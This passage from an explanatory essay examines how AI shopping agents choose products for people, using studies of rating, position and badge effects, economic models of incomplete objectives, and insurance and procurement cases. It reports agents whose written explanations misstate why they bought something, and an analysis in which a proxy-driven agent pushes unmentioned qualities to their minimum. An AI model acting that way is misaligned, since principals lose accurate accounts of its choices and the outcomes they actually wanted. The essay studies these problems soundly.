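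Ratings had a much larger effect. With an extra tenth of a star, a seller could charge 28% more to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 35% more to Claude Sonnet 4 and 67% more to GPT-4.1 without losing sales. In Kireyev's study, the median model would accept a price about 24% higher for the same increase, when ratings are converted to the five-star scale. Small differences in rating therefore strongly affected many models' choices in two quite different set-ups. In a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which Cherep and colleagues cite as background, an extra half star raised sales to people by only about 5%. In ACES, an extra tenth of a star raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 15% and 20%.

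Cherep and colleagues made the most direct comparison between people and models by giving the original product pairs from ABxLab to 30 people, who made 50 choices each. A higher rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and a lower price made them 9.4 points more likely, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. The largest effect of a higher rating among the models was 81.2 points, for OpenAI's o4 Mini.

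Some of that gap may come from averaging. If some of the thirty people like bargains and others distrust them, their differences partly cancel, whereas a single model's preferences stay much the same across trials. So the small human average doesn't prove that each person barely noticed the ratings.

When many people delegate to one model, the variety in their tastes disappears from their purchases unless they state it. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. Allouah and colleagues worry about the effect on competition. It should also concern principals who would have preferred one of the unsold staplers.

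### Position, badges and sales copy

A product's position on the page affects whether these models choose it. In ACES, a product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the two right-hand columns. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price. Position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain data list, so the effect doesn't come only from how models read images. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the effect in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1.

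A simpler test in the same study used eight listings that were identical except that one had a slightly higher rating. Choosing that listing involved no trade-off, so any shopper who noticed the difference would take it. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. The models' explanations sometimes attributed a better offer to a display error or cited a preference for the standard option.

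Badges had large effects too. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such a label might carry real information about quality. A discount badge carries less, but in the Notre Dame study, agents explicitly asked to be frugal when buying headphones consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge and called it the frugal choice, even though the page had cheaper comparable pairs without one.

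Gebreegziabher and colleagues also found this gap between words and actions elsewhere. An agent shopping for someone who valued tradition wrote that it would look for a long-established café, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Another talked about sustainability but bought the item with the bigger discount. Many shoppers want to see how agents make decisions, but an agent can name the right value in its explanation and still reveal very little about why it bought what it did.

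Sellers can also add a claim to a listing, and Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such a claim is worth. They showed a model two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, added a claim to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The claim's worth is the price premium at that point. They ran 113,472 trials in total, using headphones and coffee machines.

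At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose headphones described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers. It kept choosing them at least half the time until they cost 12.9% more, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation from "audio experts" was worth a 19.8% premium, while a warning that few were left in stock was worth only 1.6%. GPT-4o would also pay 22.3% more for a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for one that 1 out of 10 buyers returns, even though both mean the same thing.

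Claims about popularity or expert approval may be informative, so a model that pays more for a product because of them isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the two statements about returns contain the same information, and it is hard to think of a principal who would want to pay more because of the wording.

Other models responded differently. The same expert recommendation was worth 1.6% to Claude Sonnet, and the wording about returns was worth nothing to Llama 3.3 70B. Some models often overpaid even when neither product carried a claim. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time, GPT-4o mini 35% of the time, and GPT-4o only 1% of the time.

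### New versions and small changes in the prompt

An agent's choices can also change when its model is updated, even if its principal gives the same instruction. Allouah and colleagues first tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, then repeated the tests with the same products after Google replaced it with the official release. One Fitbit watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share, and the most popular office lamp and toilet paper both changed. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row of the page, while the release favoured the top.

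Small changes in the prompt also matter. Kireyev reran six models with an added sentence saying that the client was value-conscious. All six became willing to pay more for a review point, with Gemma2 9B going from $70 to $215. A person who uses that phrase might well be asking for something cheaper.

Letting the models reason in writing before they answered had the opposite effect, lowering willingness to pay in all five models tested this way. Phi-4 Mini's fell from $1,020 to $147. The highest figure among the five fell from about 15 times the lowest to about 8 times. Gemma2 9B, at $37, and Qwen3 4B, at $56, came within the range documented for people. Since shopping agents usually do some reasoning before they buy, the 16-fold spread and the gap between models and humans may both be smaller in practice than the main results suggest. But ratings still had very large effects on most of the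 agents in ABxLab, which also wrote out their thoughts before each action.

When a principal states a preference, models tend to follow it, sometimes too far. Khan and colleagues raised GPT-4.1 Nano's rate of choosing the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70% by asking it to focus on price. In Cherep and colleagues' ABxLab experiments, a single sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget", made price dominate the choice and largely suppressed everything else. People on tight budgets usually still care whether the product works, so a principal who states one preference may need to state several more to keep the agent from ignoring them.

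### What the tests leave out

The shops in these studies were mostly imitations, and the choices were simpler than real ones. PriceBench covers only hotels in one city, ABxLab compares two products at a time, and ACES puts everything the model needs on one page. The seller-cue audit used only six pairs of products in each category, so its percentages could change with other products. The experiments also gave the agent no principal to consult, so a model that would otherwise have asked a question had to guess.

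Many of the tested models are also old by late 2026. The audit of sales copy ran its full set of tests on GPT-4o, and the Amazon seller study used mostly small models. PriceBench tested the newest models, the GPT-5.4 family. None of the six studies tested Muse or Grok, which place most of the agent orders that Forter sees. The exact numbers are therefore weak evidence of what those agents are buying now.

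Some findings look more durable. Position affected choices in several separate experiments, across many models and page designs. Capability also showed no link to how models traded off price and quality, so there is little reason to expect a better model to match its principal's tastes. It may even apply the wrong tastes more consistently.

### Which coffee these models would buy

GPT-5.4 is very sensitive to price, but it also gives hotel reviews more weight than the documented human buyers do. Phi-4 Mini hardly responds to price. The results as a whole don't support a general claim that AI agents are frugal or extravagant.

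The estimates below use the published weights to give a rough illustration of what this would mean for the coffee order. They include only price and rating, and they assume that weights from hotels or household goods carry over to coffee and that a tenth of a star equals two tenths of a point on the hotel scale. The loss is the average shortfall per order compared with the best of the three bags for that person.

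| Model | Buys A ($14, rated 4.1) | Buys B ($19, rated 4.5) | Buys C ($22, rated 4.5) | Loss to the original principal | Loss to someone who cares about none of the extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | 54% | 32% | 14% | $2.60 | $1.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 47% | 17% | $2.05 | $2.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 50% | 39% | $2.00 | $4.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3% | 54% | 43% | $1.83 | $4.38 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 5% | 50% | 45% | $1.98 | $4.40 |

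Gemma2 9B would buy the cheap bag more than half the time, and GPT-4.1 almost never would. Yet the original principal loses around $2 an order with most of these models. The models that avoid A can distinguish B from C only by a $3 price difference, because the calculation includes neither the familiar roaster nor the fair-trade label. They often buy the right coffee, but they choose it by rating and price, and would make the same choice for someone who had never heard of the roaster.

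The choice of model matters more to the person who just wants plain coffee. They lose $1.91 per order with Gemma2 9B and more than twice that with GPT-4.1, which keeps paying for a rating they don't care about.

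## Why an incomplete objective favours price

An agent that fills the coffee order by price alone buys Option A. This saves $5 compared with the familiar roaster's bag but leaves the principal $3.80 worse off, because they value that bag's better rating, familiar seller and safer delivery at $8.80 in total.

The agent's objective contained only the $5. Objectives often end up this way because price is easy to include. Every shop states it before the sale, in the same unit for coffee and televisions, and a budget is often the only number a principal mentions. But quality may become clear only after weeks of use, and no shop lists how much a particular customer trusts the seller.

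### What a longer search does to quality

If cheaper products are even slightly worse on average, an agent that ignores quality and looks for the lowest price will tend to find low quality too. This tendency grows with the number of options it searches.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Measure price (P) and hidden quality (Q) in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the correlation between them. If the two follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve), quality splits into a part that moves with price and a part that doesn't:

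Q = rP + √(1 − r²) × Z

Z has an average of zero and is unrelated to price. An agent that looks only at price is as likely to pick an option with a high Z as one with a low Z, so Z drops out of the average:

expected quality of the cheapest of n options = r × (expected minimum of n normal draws)

The table applies this with r = 0.3, a fairly weak link between price and quality. The last two columns give the result in dollars, assuming that one standard deviation of price is $3 and that the principal would pay $4 for one standard deviation of quality. These figures are invented.

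| Options searched | Price of the cheapest | Its expected quality | Value compared with a random pick | Value compared with the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 SD below average | 0.46 SD below average | +$2.77 | −$3.72 |
| 100 | 2.51 SD below average | 0.75 SD below average | +$4.51 | −$6.07 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 SD below average | 0.97 SD below average | +$5.83 | −$7.84 |

With 1,000 options, the cheapest has an expected quality below that of about 83% of the products on sale. The principal still gains from the search, because the lower price outweighs the lower quality. But the gap between what the agent buys and what it could have bought grows with the number of options, because a wider search also finds more products that are both good and reasonably priced, and an agent that compares only prices can't recognise them.

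For some products, the more the agent searches, the worse off the principal is. This happens when r times the value of a standard deviation of quality exceeds a standard deviation of price, which in this example means that a standard deviation of quality is worth more than $10. If it is worth $12, as it might be for a phone charger that could catch fire, the cheapest of 10 options is 92 cents worse than a random pick, and the cheapest of 1,000 is $1.94 worse. An agent that can compare thousands of listings lacks the limited protection a person gets from growing bored after one page of results.

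The correlation between price and quality varies between markets. It is close to zero for the two boxes of ibuprofen. Both contain the same drug, so choosing the cheaper one sacrifices no quality. The bell curve may also overestimate quality at very low prices, because the cheapest listing is sometimes a fake. A filter, such as a minimum rating, helps to the extent that it weakens the link between price and quality among the remaining options.

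### An agent that can trade quality away

So far the agent has only chosen from the products available. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a more powerful agent that can change the options, and work out when an incomplete objective does unlimited damage.

In this model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the agent a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the agent improves that objective as far as resources allow.

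The paper's first theorem is that if the agent's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If durability, for example, were omitted and still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute the objective mentions, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

An attribute at its floor is not a disaster if the person cares little about it. The second theorem gives two conditions that together ensure the agent eventually pushes the person's utility below a given level, however low. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. The usual reason the first condition holds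 is diminishing returns. The more of an attribute a person already has, the less they gain by putting further resources into it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. To see why, suppose a coffee producer can put resources into cheapness (x) or quality (y), subject to x² + y² = 100, and the buyer's utility is x + y.

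| Cheapness | Quality | Utility to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

If the producer starts with expensive, excellent coffee and aims only to make it cheaper, the buyer benefits at first. Anyone who checked halfway would conclude that the objective was working. But the producer keeps making the coffee cheaper until quality reaches zero, and the buyer ends up worse off than at the start.

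One of the paper's two remedies is to forbid the agent from changing anything the objective omits, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. A shopping agent would then look for the same bag of coffee from the same roaster at a lower price. This is safe, but the agent would never discover a better coffee. The remedy is generally hard to apply because the list of things to leave unchanged is long and partly unknown.

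The other remedy is for the person to revise the objective as the agent works. This fails with an agent that would sacrifice a great deal of an omitted attribute for a negligible gain on the proxy. The only safe response to such an agent is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from omitted attributes goes into the mentioned ones. The person can then name the attributes that currently give them the most utility per unit of resources, let the agent make small changes, and name new ones when the ranking shifts. In the table, that means asking for cheaper coffee until cheapness reaches about 7 and then stopping. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state if the person names the right attributes at each step.

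All this depends on the person seeing the results in time. A coffee drinker finds out about a bad bag within days, but someone with poor home insurance may not find out until the house floods.

### Why a weaker incentive can work better

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designers of AI systems to people who write contracts, because neither can spell out everything they want. Economists have studied incomplete contracts for decades, and one of their better-known results is that an employer should sometimes stop rewarding what it can measure.

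Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees a noisy measure of performance (x) on each and pays

wage = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

where β is fixed pay and each α is the strength of the incentive on one task. If the employer can't measure a task at all, it can't pay for it. The best contract maximises the joint surplus of employer and worker:

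joint surplus = benefit of the work − cost of effort − ½ρ × (variance of the wage)

Here ρ is the worker's aversion to risk. The last term is there because a bonus based on a noisy measure makes the worker's income uncertain, which leaves a risk-averse worker worse off.

When a worker has a single task, a bigger bonus brings more effort, and the only reason to limit it is the risk it puts on the worker. When several tasks compete for the worker's attention, a bonus on one also draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive on the measured one should be. The best bonus may be zero, even when the employer has a good measure and the worker responds strongly to money. Their main example is paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and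 writing.

Suppose h hours of comparing prices for a purchase are worth $100 × √h to a company. Hours spent checking suppliers are worth the same, but nobody can measure the result. On a fixed wage, the company's buyer works ten hours and has no reason to neglect either task, so he spends five hours on each, which is worth $447 in total. With a bonus for savings, he works twelve hours but spends them all on comparing prices, which is worth only $346.

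The same paper suggests two other ways to protect the unmeasured task. The employer can restrict what the worker does, since a rule can replace a reward when performance is hard to judge. For example, a principal who can't score reliability can still forbid purchases from unknown sellers. Or the employer can split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. Similarly, one agent could shortlist acceptable options without regard to savings, and a second could look for the lowest price among them.

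An AI agent has no wage or dislike of risk unless a developer builds them in, but its attention may still be limited. If it can open only ten pages before buying and uses all ten to compare prices, it will learn nothing about which sellers deliver on time. The weight that its instructions or training put on price plays the same role as the bonus.

### A fixed catalogue and sellers who respond

Neither model describes the coffee order very well. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, the agent trades a little durability for a slightly better score, which an agent choosing among three bags can't do. If the roaster put Option B on sale for $13, an agent that chose on price alone would buy the best coffee for this principal by accident. The loss is also limited, because the worst of the three bags is only $4.00 worse than the best.

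In a fixed catalogue, an incomplete objective causes harm only by affecting which product the agent selects, and the amount of harm depends on how price and quality are related across the products. A very large catalogue is closer to the model because it nearly always contains another product that is slightly cheaper and slightly worse.

The stronger result requires sellers to respond. If they learn that agents rank products by price, one of them can remove a feature the agents don't check, charge less and take the sale. A competitor that keeps the feature has higher costs and loses business until it removes it too. Sellers are then making the same trades as the agent in the proof, and hidden quality falls towards the minimum set by the law or the right to a refund. The multitask model also fits sellers well. They have limited money and attention, and a buyer who rewards only low prices gives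 them a strong incentive on just one of their tasks.

Redesigning a product for purchasing agents makes sense only when many buyers choose in the same way. Agents still make only a tiny share of purchases, so few manufacturers have reason to do it yet. Sellers will probably rewrite their listings first, because that is much cheaper.

People often sum up both problems as Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that separates four processes covered by the law, two of which matter here. First, choosing the option that scores best on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors, even if nobody is trying to exploit them. Second, once others know the measure, they can change their behaviour to score well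 on it. A better search can make the selection problem worse immediately, whereas sellers may take years to adapt.

### Shopbots and the price of a known name

BargainFinder, a shopping program that Andersen Consulting launched in 1995, compared the price of a CD at several online stores. About a third of the stores blocked it because they didn't want to compete on price alone. Tete-a-Tete, a later research system from the MIT Media Lab, was designed to solve that problem by letting buyers' and sellers' agents negotiate over delivery times, warranties and return policies as well as price.

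People who used price-comparison tools, or shopbots, cared about more than price. *Consumer Decision-making at an Internet Shopbot* (Smith and Brynjolfsson, 2001) followed 20,268 people choosing books from 33 retailers over 69 days. The retailers offered identical copies of each book, so their offers differed only in price, service and seller. The three best-known retailers could charge $1.72 more than lesser-known ones and still compete equally. Smith and Brynjolfsson concluded that shoppers used a familiar brand as a sign that the retailer would keep promises they had no good way to enforce, such as delivering on time.

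*Brands Still Matter, Even for Shopbots*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an earlier analysis by the same researchers in which 51% of shoppers did not choose the cheapest offer. These shoppers had gone to a website specifically to compare prices, and the offers each of them compared were for the same book. An agent that always bought the cheapest offer would have chosen differently from that 51%.

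The shopbot did little damage because it left the decision to the shopper. It could show offers without information about which sellers the shopper trusted, because the shopper supplied that information by choosing which offer to click. When an agent also makes the purchase, the shopper's choice no longer corrects for the missing information.

### Comparison sites and insurance cover

UK insurance offers a much larger test, in a market where sellers had time to respond. Price-comparison websites collect quotes from many insurers and rank them in a way that makes price prominent. In 2013 they sold about a third of the country's 26.6 million motor policies. Critics say that insurers have since cut cover or raised the excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays) to reach a lower headline price.

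The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers, reviewed 14 comparison sites in *Price comparison websites in the general insurance sector* (2014) and found some support for this. It found that the sites showed price more prominently than other information, and that many people bought the cheapest policy even when it might not suit them. Some mistakenly believed that cover was much the same at any price. Others thought the site had picked the best policy for their needs, although on some sites the "top provider" was just the cheapest. The FCA concluded that this focus on price made insurers more inclined to remove features from their policies, but noted that insurers also did this elsewhere in the market.

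Three years later, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law, reached a more favourable view. Its *Digital comparison tools* (2017) says the sites save people time and make suppliers compete harder. The CMA found no general evidence of harmful hollowing out, though it found problems with how sites presented excesses. It still saw enough risk to recommend better measures of quality.

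*The search for insurance quality goes on* (2017), by the consumer group Fairer Finance, argues that the CMA ran the wrong test. By its account, the CMA compared the claims of people who bought through comparison sites with those of people who bought directly, and found no significant difference. But if competition on the sites had led insurers to cut cover everywhere, both groups would have suffered equally. Following the terms of policies over time would show whether cover had been cut.

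This is a good objection, but a list of removed features wouldn't settle the matter either, because Fairer Finance accepts that some changes let people pay only for what they need. Home insurance used to include cover for gardens and bicycles as standard, and someone with neither is better off without it. New exclusions in the core of a policy are more worrying, since few customers would knowingly choose them.

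Whether comparison sites lead insurers to cut cover is still disputed. In evidence to the House of Lords, published in the Financial Services Regulation Committee's *The regulation of the consumer insurance market* (2026), James Daley, the head of Fairer Finance, said that an insurer must be among the top five brands on a comparison site to sell a policy there. He described new "essentials" motor policies that leave out windscreens, just as built-in electronics are making windscreens more expensive to replace. Alastair Reed of the consumer organisation Which? said that firms that invest in better products lose out to those that undercut them. *Comparison sites dominant channel but AI ‘climbing up the charts’* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the brokers' trade body also told the committee that insurers "strip out cover" for the sites. The comparison sites' own trade body, the DCA, replied that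 its members make sure consumers can compare features and cover as well as price.

Nearly all these witnesses have something to gain. Brokers compete with comparison sites, and Fairer Finance publishes its own product ratings. Claims data should be more neutral, but the trends differ by type of insurance. The FCA's *Response to Which?’s super-complaint on addressing poor consumer outcomes* (2025) shows that insurers accepted 71% of claims on combined buildings and contents policies in 2024, down from 76% in 2022. Over the same period, acceptance rose from 78% to 86% for annual European travel policies and stayed at 99% for motor insurance, where comparison sites are especially important. Daley considers the motor figure misleading because firms define claims differently.

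Price competition has probably reduced the cover in some policies, but the harm to customers remains unproven. The FCA planned to begin studying in early 2026 how sales methods affect customers. In October, the Lords committee urged it to go "further and faster" (Simms, 2026, *Lords Committee demands FCA goes further and faster on home, travel insurance*).

In an AA survey of more than 16,000 drivers, half didn't know that a cheap policy from a comparison site might exclude windscreen cover or a courtesy car, according to Actuarial Post's *Comment on CMA report into price comparison websites*. The AA sells insurance and so has an interest in this result, but the result fits the FCA's interviews. People who answer a long list of personal questions tend to assume that someone has used the answers to check the product. A principal who has had a long conversation with an AI agent may well assume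 the same.

### Public works at the lowest price

Governments have also tried buying on price alone, and a rule change in Turin makes the effects measurable. Italian public bodies had awarded most construction contracts through average-bid auctions, which automatically reject the lowest prices and choose a bid near the average. In 2003, after a case of collusion between bidders, Turin began awarding contracts to the lowest bidder, unless officials judged the bid unreliable. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013) compares Turin's results after the change with those of similar public bodies that kept the old system.

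Winning prices fell by about 13% of the reserve price, the most the city was willing to pay. But cost overruns grew by 6% of the reserve price, and delays grew by 28% of the time the contract allowed. On a contract with a €1 million reserve price, the city would have saved about €130,000 at signing and then paid €60,000 more in overruns, not counting any losses from the longer delays. Decarolis estimates that, overall, renegotiation after the award consumed at least half of the savings.

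In theory, the lowest bid tends to come from a firm that is less likely to do what it promised, which is a risk for anyone who buys from the cheapest unknown seller. Builders don't know exactly what a job will cost when they bid. One that can easily abandon the contract or demand more money later can bid very low, because it won't bear the full loss if costs rise. Decarolis cites an earlier study by Cameron of 93 long-term contracts to supply US electricity utilities, which found that lowest-price auctions raised the probability of a breach by 50%.

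Checking the bids helped limit overruns and delays. The County of Turin made the same switch but lengthened its review of bids by almost twice as much as the city did. Its savings were smaller, at about 8% of the reserve price. Its overruns and delays rose only a third as much as the city's, and Decarolis could not statistically distinguish the increases from zero. But checks cost money, delay the award and lead bidders to offer smaller discounts.

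Simply avoiding the cheapest offer is not a good alternative. *Comparing public procurement auctions* (Decarolis, 2018) estimates that average-bid auctions lose at least 11% to 41% in efficiency compared with lowest-price auctions that include checks. Under the average-bid rule, firms try to guess what the others will bid, and the winner is often just the one that guessed well. Similarly, an agent that always bought the mid-priced coffee would avoid the suspicious bargain, but its choice would still have nothing to do with what the principal wants.

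### What protects quality, and how ratings become a target

Several things keep quality from falling to the minimum. One is repeat business, which gives sellers a reason to look after customers who notice good service and come back. The coffee principal did both, and the roaster earned six orders. An agent that starts from scratch each time and sorts by price doesn't take those deliveries into account. If most customers used such agents, the roaster would have less reason to keep up its standards.

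Returns make poor quality expensive for the seller and limit the buyer's loss. They work best for faults that appear quickly. A buyer can't return a kettle that breaks after the return deadline, or an insurance policy that turns out not to cover a storm that has already happened.

A more direct approach is to give quality a price. Public buyers in Europe and the United States increasingly use scoring auctions, in which each bid earns points for cheapness and for other attributes, and the highest total wins. An agent can score the coffees the same way, in dollars:

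| What the score includes | A | B | C | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −$14.00 | −$19.00 | −$22.00 | A |
| Price and rating | −$14.00 | −$15.00 | −$18.00 | A |
| Price, rating and delivery risk | −$16.00 | −$15.20 | −$18.20 | B |

Adding the rating at the value this principal puts on it doesn't change the agent's choice, because the better rating is worth $4 and B costs $5 more. The agent switches to B only once the score also includes the risk of a failed delivery. It does so without knowing that the principal likes the roaster, so an incomplete objective can still produce the right purchase, though the margin here is only 80 cents.

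Sellers can also design products to raise a score. Insurance comparison sites already show star ratings from Defaqto, which measure how comprehensive a policy is. Defaqto told the CMA that more policies were earning four or five stars than before, which looked like evidence against hollowing out. Fairer Finance replied that insurers were collecting points for superfluous features while reducing benefits that mattered more. If so, insurers are now designing policies around the rating, as they did with price, at the expense of useful cover. Fairer Finance competes with Defaqto, so its claim calls for some caution, but any points system that counts features gives sellers an incentive to do this.

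Customer reviews have a different weakness, which is that people can write them before they have used what they bought. Daley told the Financial Services Regulation Committee that most insurers score highly on the review site Trustpilot because most reviewers have never made a claim and wrote their review minutes after buying. Those reviews may be honest, but they describe the purchase, not how the insurer handles a claim. Coffee reviews are more useful in this respect because people usually drink the coffee before they rate it.

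An agent that always picks the top-rated product will overestimate its quality, even if the reviews are honest and well timed, because a rating based on a few reviews is partly luck. If luck accounts for half of the variation in ratings, and both luck and true quality follow a bell curve, then on average luck also accounts for half of the top product's lead over the mean rating. Comparing more products increases both that lead and the overestimate.

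Sellers also have a strong reason to inflate their ratings, because many models will pay much more for a slightly better one. Suppose the seller of Option A pays for enough flattering reviews to raise its rating from 4.1 to 4.5. The coffee is no better and one parcel in ten still goes missing, but A's score in the last row of the table rises from −$16.00 to −$12.00, and the agent goes back to buying A.

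## Learning preferences from past choices

An agent that scores only what the shop displays can't tell that the coffee buyer likes the roaster, but the buyer's six earlier orders provide some evidence of it. The agent can start with a guess about what the buyer values, calculate how likely each order would be if the guess were right, and adjust the guess to fit the orders. Statisticians call this Bayesian inference.

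### Six orders of the same coffee

Let v be the most the buyer would pay to get Option B instead of Option A. In the original example, v is $8.80. B costs $5 more than A, so the buyer gains v − $5 by choosing B.

The agent doesn't know v. Suppose it considers three values, $1, $5 and $9, and starts by treating them as equally likely. This starting guess is the prior. The agent then needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed order under each value of v. A logit model, like the one Kireyev fitted to the hotel bookings, supplies it:

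Pr(buyer picks B) = σ(0.5 × (v − 5))

The 0.5 sets how reliably the buyer picks the better option. At zero, they would choose at random, and at a very high value they would almost always pick the better option. At 0.5, a buyer for whom B is $4 better picks it 88% of the time.

After each order, the agent multiplies the probability of each v by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If A was on sale at $14 every time, the orders change the guess like this:

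| Value of v | Prior | Chance of ordering B | After one order | After six orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 33% | 12% | 8% | under 0.001% |
| $5 | 33% | 50% | 33% | 3% |
| $9 | 33% | 88% | 59% | 97% |

To predict the next order, the agent averages the chances in the third column, weighted by the updated probabilities. This gives an 87% chance that the buyer will choose B over A, up from 50% before the agent saw any orders.

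The 97% overstates how much the agent has learned about v. If the agent had also considered a v of $15, six orders would leave it 67% confident in $15 and only 32% confident in $9. It has never seen the buyer refuse the roaster's coffee at a higher price, so the orders give a lower bound on v but no upper bound. The agent's beliefs about how far v lies above the lower bound come from its prior. Another order at $19 would hardly help, since a buyer with a v of $15 is only 1.13 times as likely to place it as one with a v of $9. An order at $24 would help more, since the buyer with the higher v would be 2.4 times as likely to place it.

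### Habit, taste or nothing else on sale

Even if the agent knew v exactly, it could not tell what the buyer is paying for, because at least four explanations fit the six orders. The buyer may want well-rated, reliable coffee from anyone (taste), or this roaster's coffee in particular (loyalty). They may press "buy again" without looking at anything else (habit). Or the roaster may have been the only seller that delivered to their address. The table gives each explanation an equal prior and an invented but plausible chance of producing a repeat order.

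| Explanation | Chance of one repeat | Chance of six | Updated probability | What to buy if a new seller offers equally good coffee for $16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 88% | 47% | 17.5% | The new coffee |
| Loyalty | 88% | 47% | 17.5% | The roaster's |
| Habit | 95% | 74% | 27.5% | Depends on what they would want if they looked |
| No alternative | 100% | 100% | 37.5% | The orders don't help |

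The perfect record of repeat purchases slightly favours the explanations that involve the least preference. People who compare options occasionally pick something else, whereas people who don't compare, or can't, buy the same thing every time. After 20 identical orders, the probability that taste or loyalty explains them would fall to about 10%. An agent that counts repeat purchases as evidence of devotion can therefore become more confident in a preference when it should become less confident.

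The agent needs a record of which other coffees were on the page, what they cost, and whether the buyer scrolled past them. The shop may have that record, but an agent working from emailed receipts does not. Economists have tried to separate brand habit from taste using much larger sets of purchases, but asking the buyer a single question might distinguish the two faster.

Most current agents don't do this arithmetic. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that users' stated preferences are often highly informative but sparse, so developers frequently rely on preferences an agent can infer from behaviour. An agent may place past interactions in the model's prompt, retrieve the relevant ones, or condense them into a short description of the user. A description is convenient but can discard the uncertainty. An agent that writes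 "loyal to this roaster" in its notes has picked one of the four explanations, and next month it will probably treat the note as fact.

### Showing and telling

Language models are fairly good at inferring preferences from choices without explicit arithmetic. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an AI agent learns more from what people choose or from what they write about their preferences. They recruited US adults online and analysed the results of 267, after excluding six who wrote uninformative instructions and 23 who pasted text into theirs.

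Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices as they did. They then chose between 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare the agents' picks with theirs. A bonus depended on a lottery that either the person or one of the agents had chosen, so careless instructions could cost them money.

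Ellis and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and measured its match rate on the new pairs.

| Information about the person | Match rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

A standard economic model, fitted to the same 13 choices with a logit error like the one in the coffee example, reached 75%, which is statistically indistinguishable from Claude's 74%. The two made the same prediction 80% of the time.

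Two choices did as well as the written instructions when both came from the harder pairs of lotteries, or both from pairs designed to catch departures from standard theory. Choices from the easy pairs revealed little about the individual, because one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payout, so nearly everyone chose the same way. Like the harder pairs, the coffee order at $24 is informative because the buyer could reasonably have gone either way.

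The instructions fell short mainly because of how people wrote them. Human instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People wrote "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude wrote "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did. Claude's instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so these preferences can be put into words, but most people didn't manage it.

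People whose choices broke the rules of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, had the most trouble. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, which under the theory should not change the preference. Among people who showed no such reversals, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the match rate from instructions and 2.6 points in the rate from choices.

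Results also varied a lot around the average advantage of three points. Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked everyone which agent they wanted to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that served them better, which is not significantly different from guessing. Most picked the agent they believed was at least as good, but their beliefs were often wrong. Letting users decide how an agent learns about them is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

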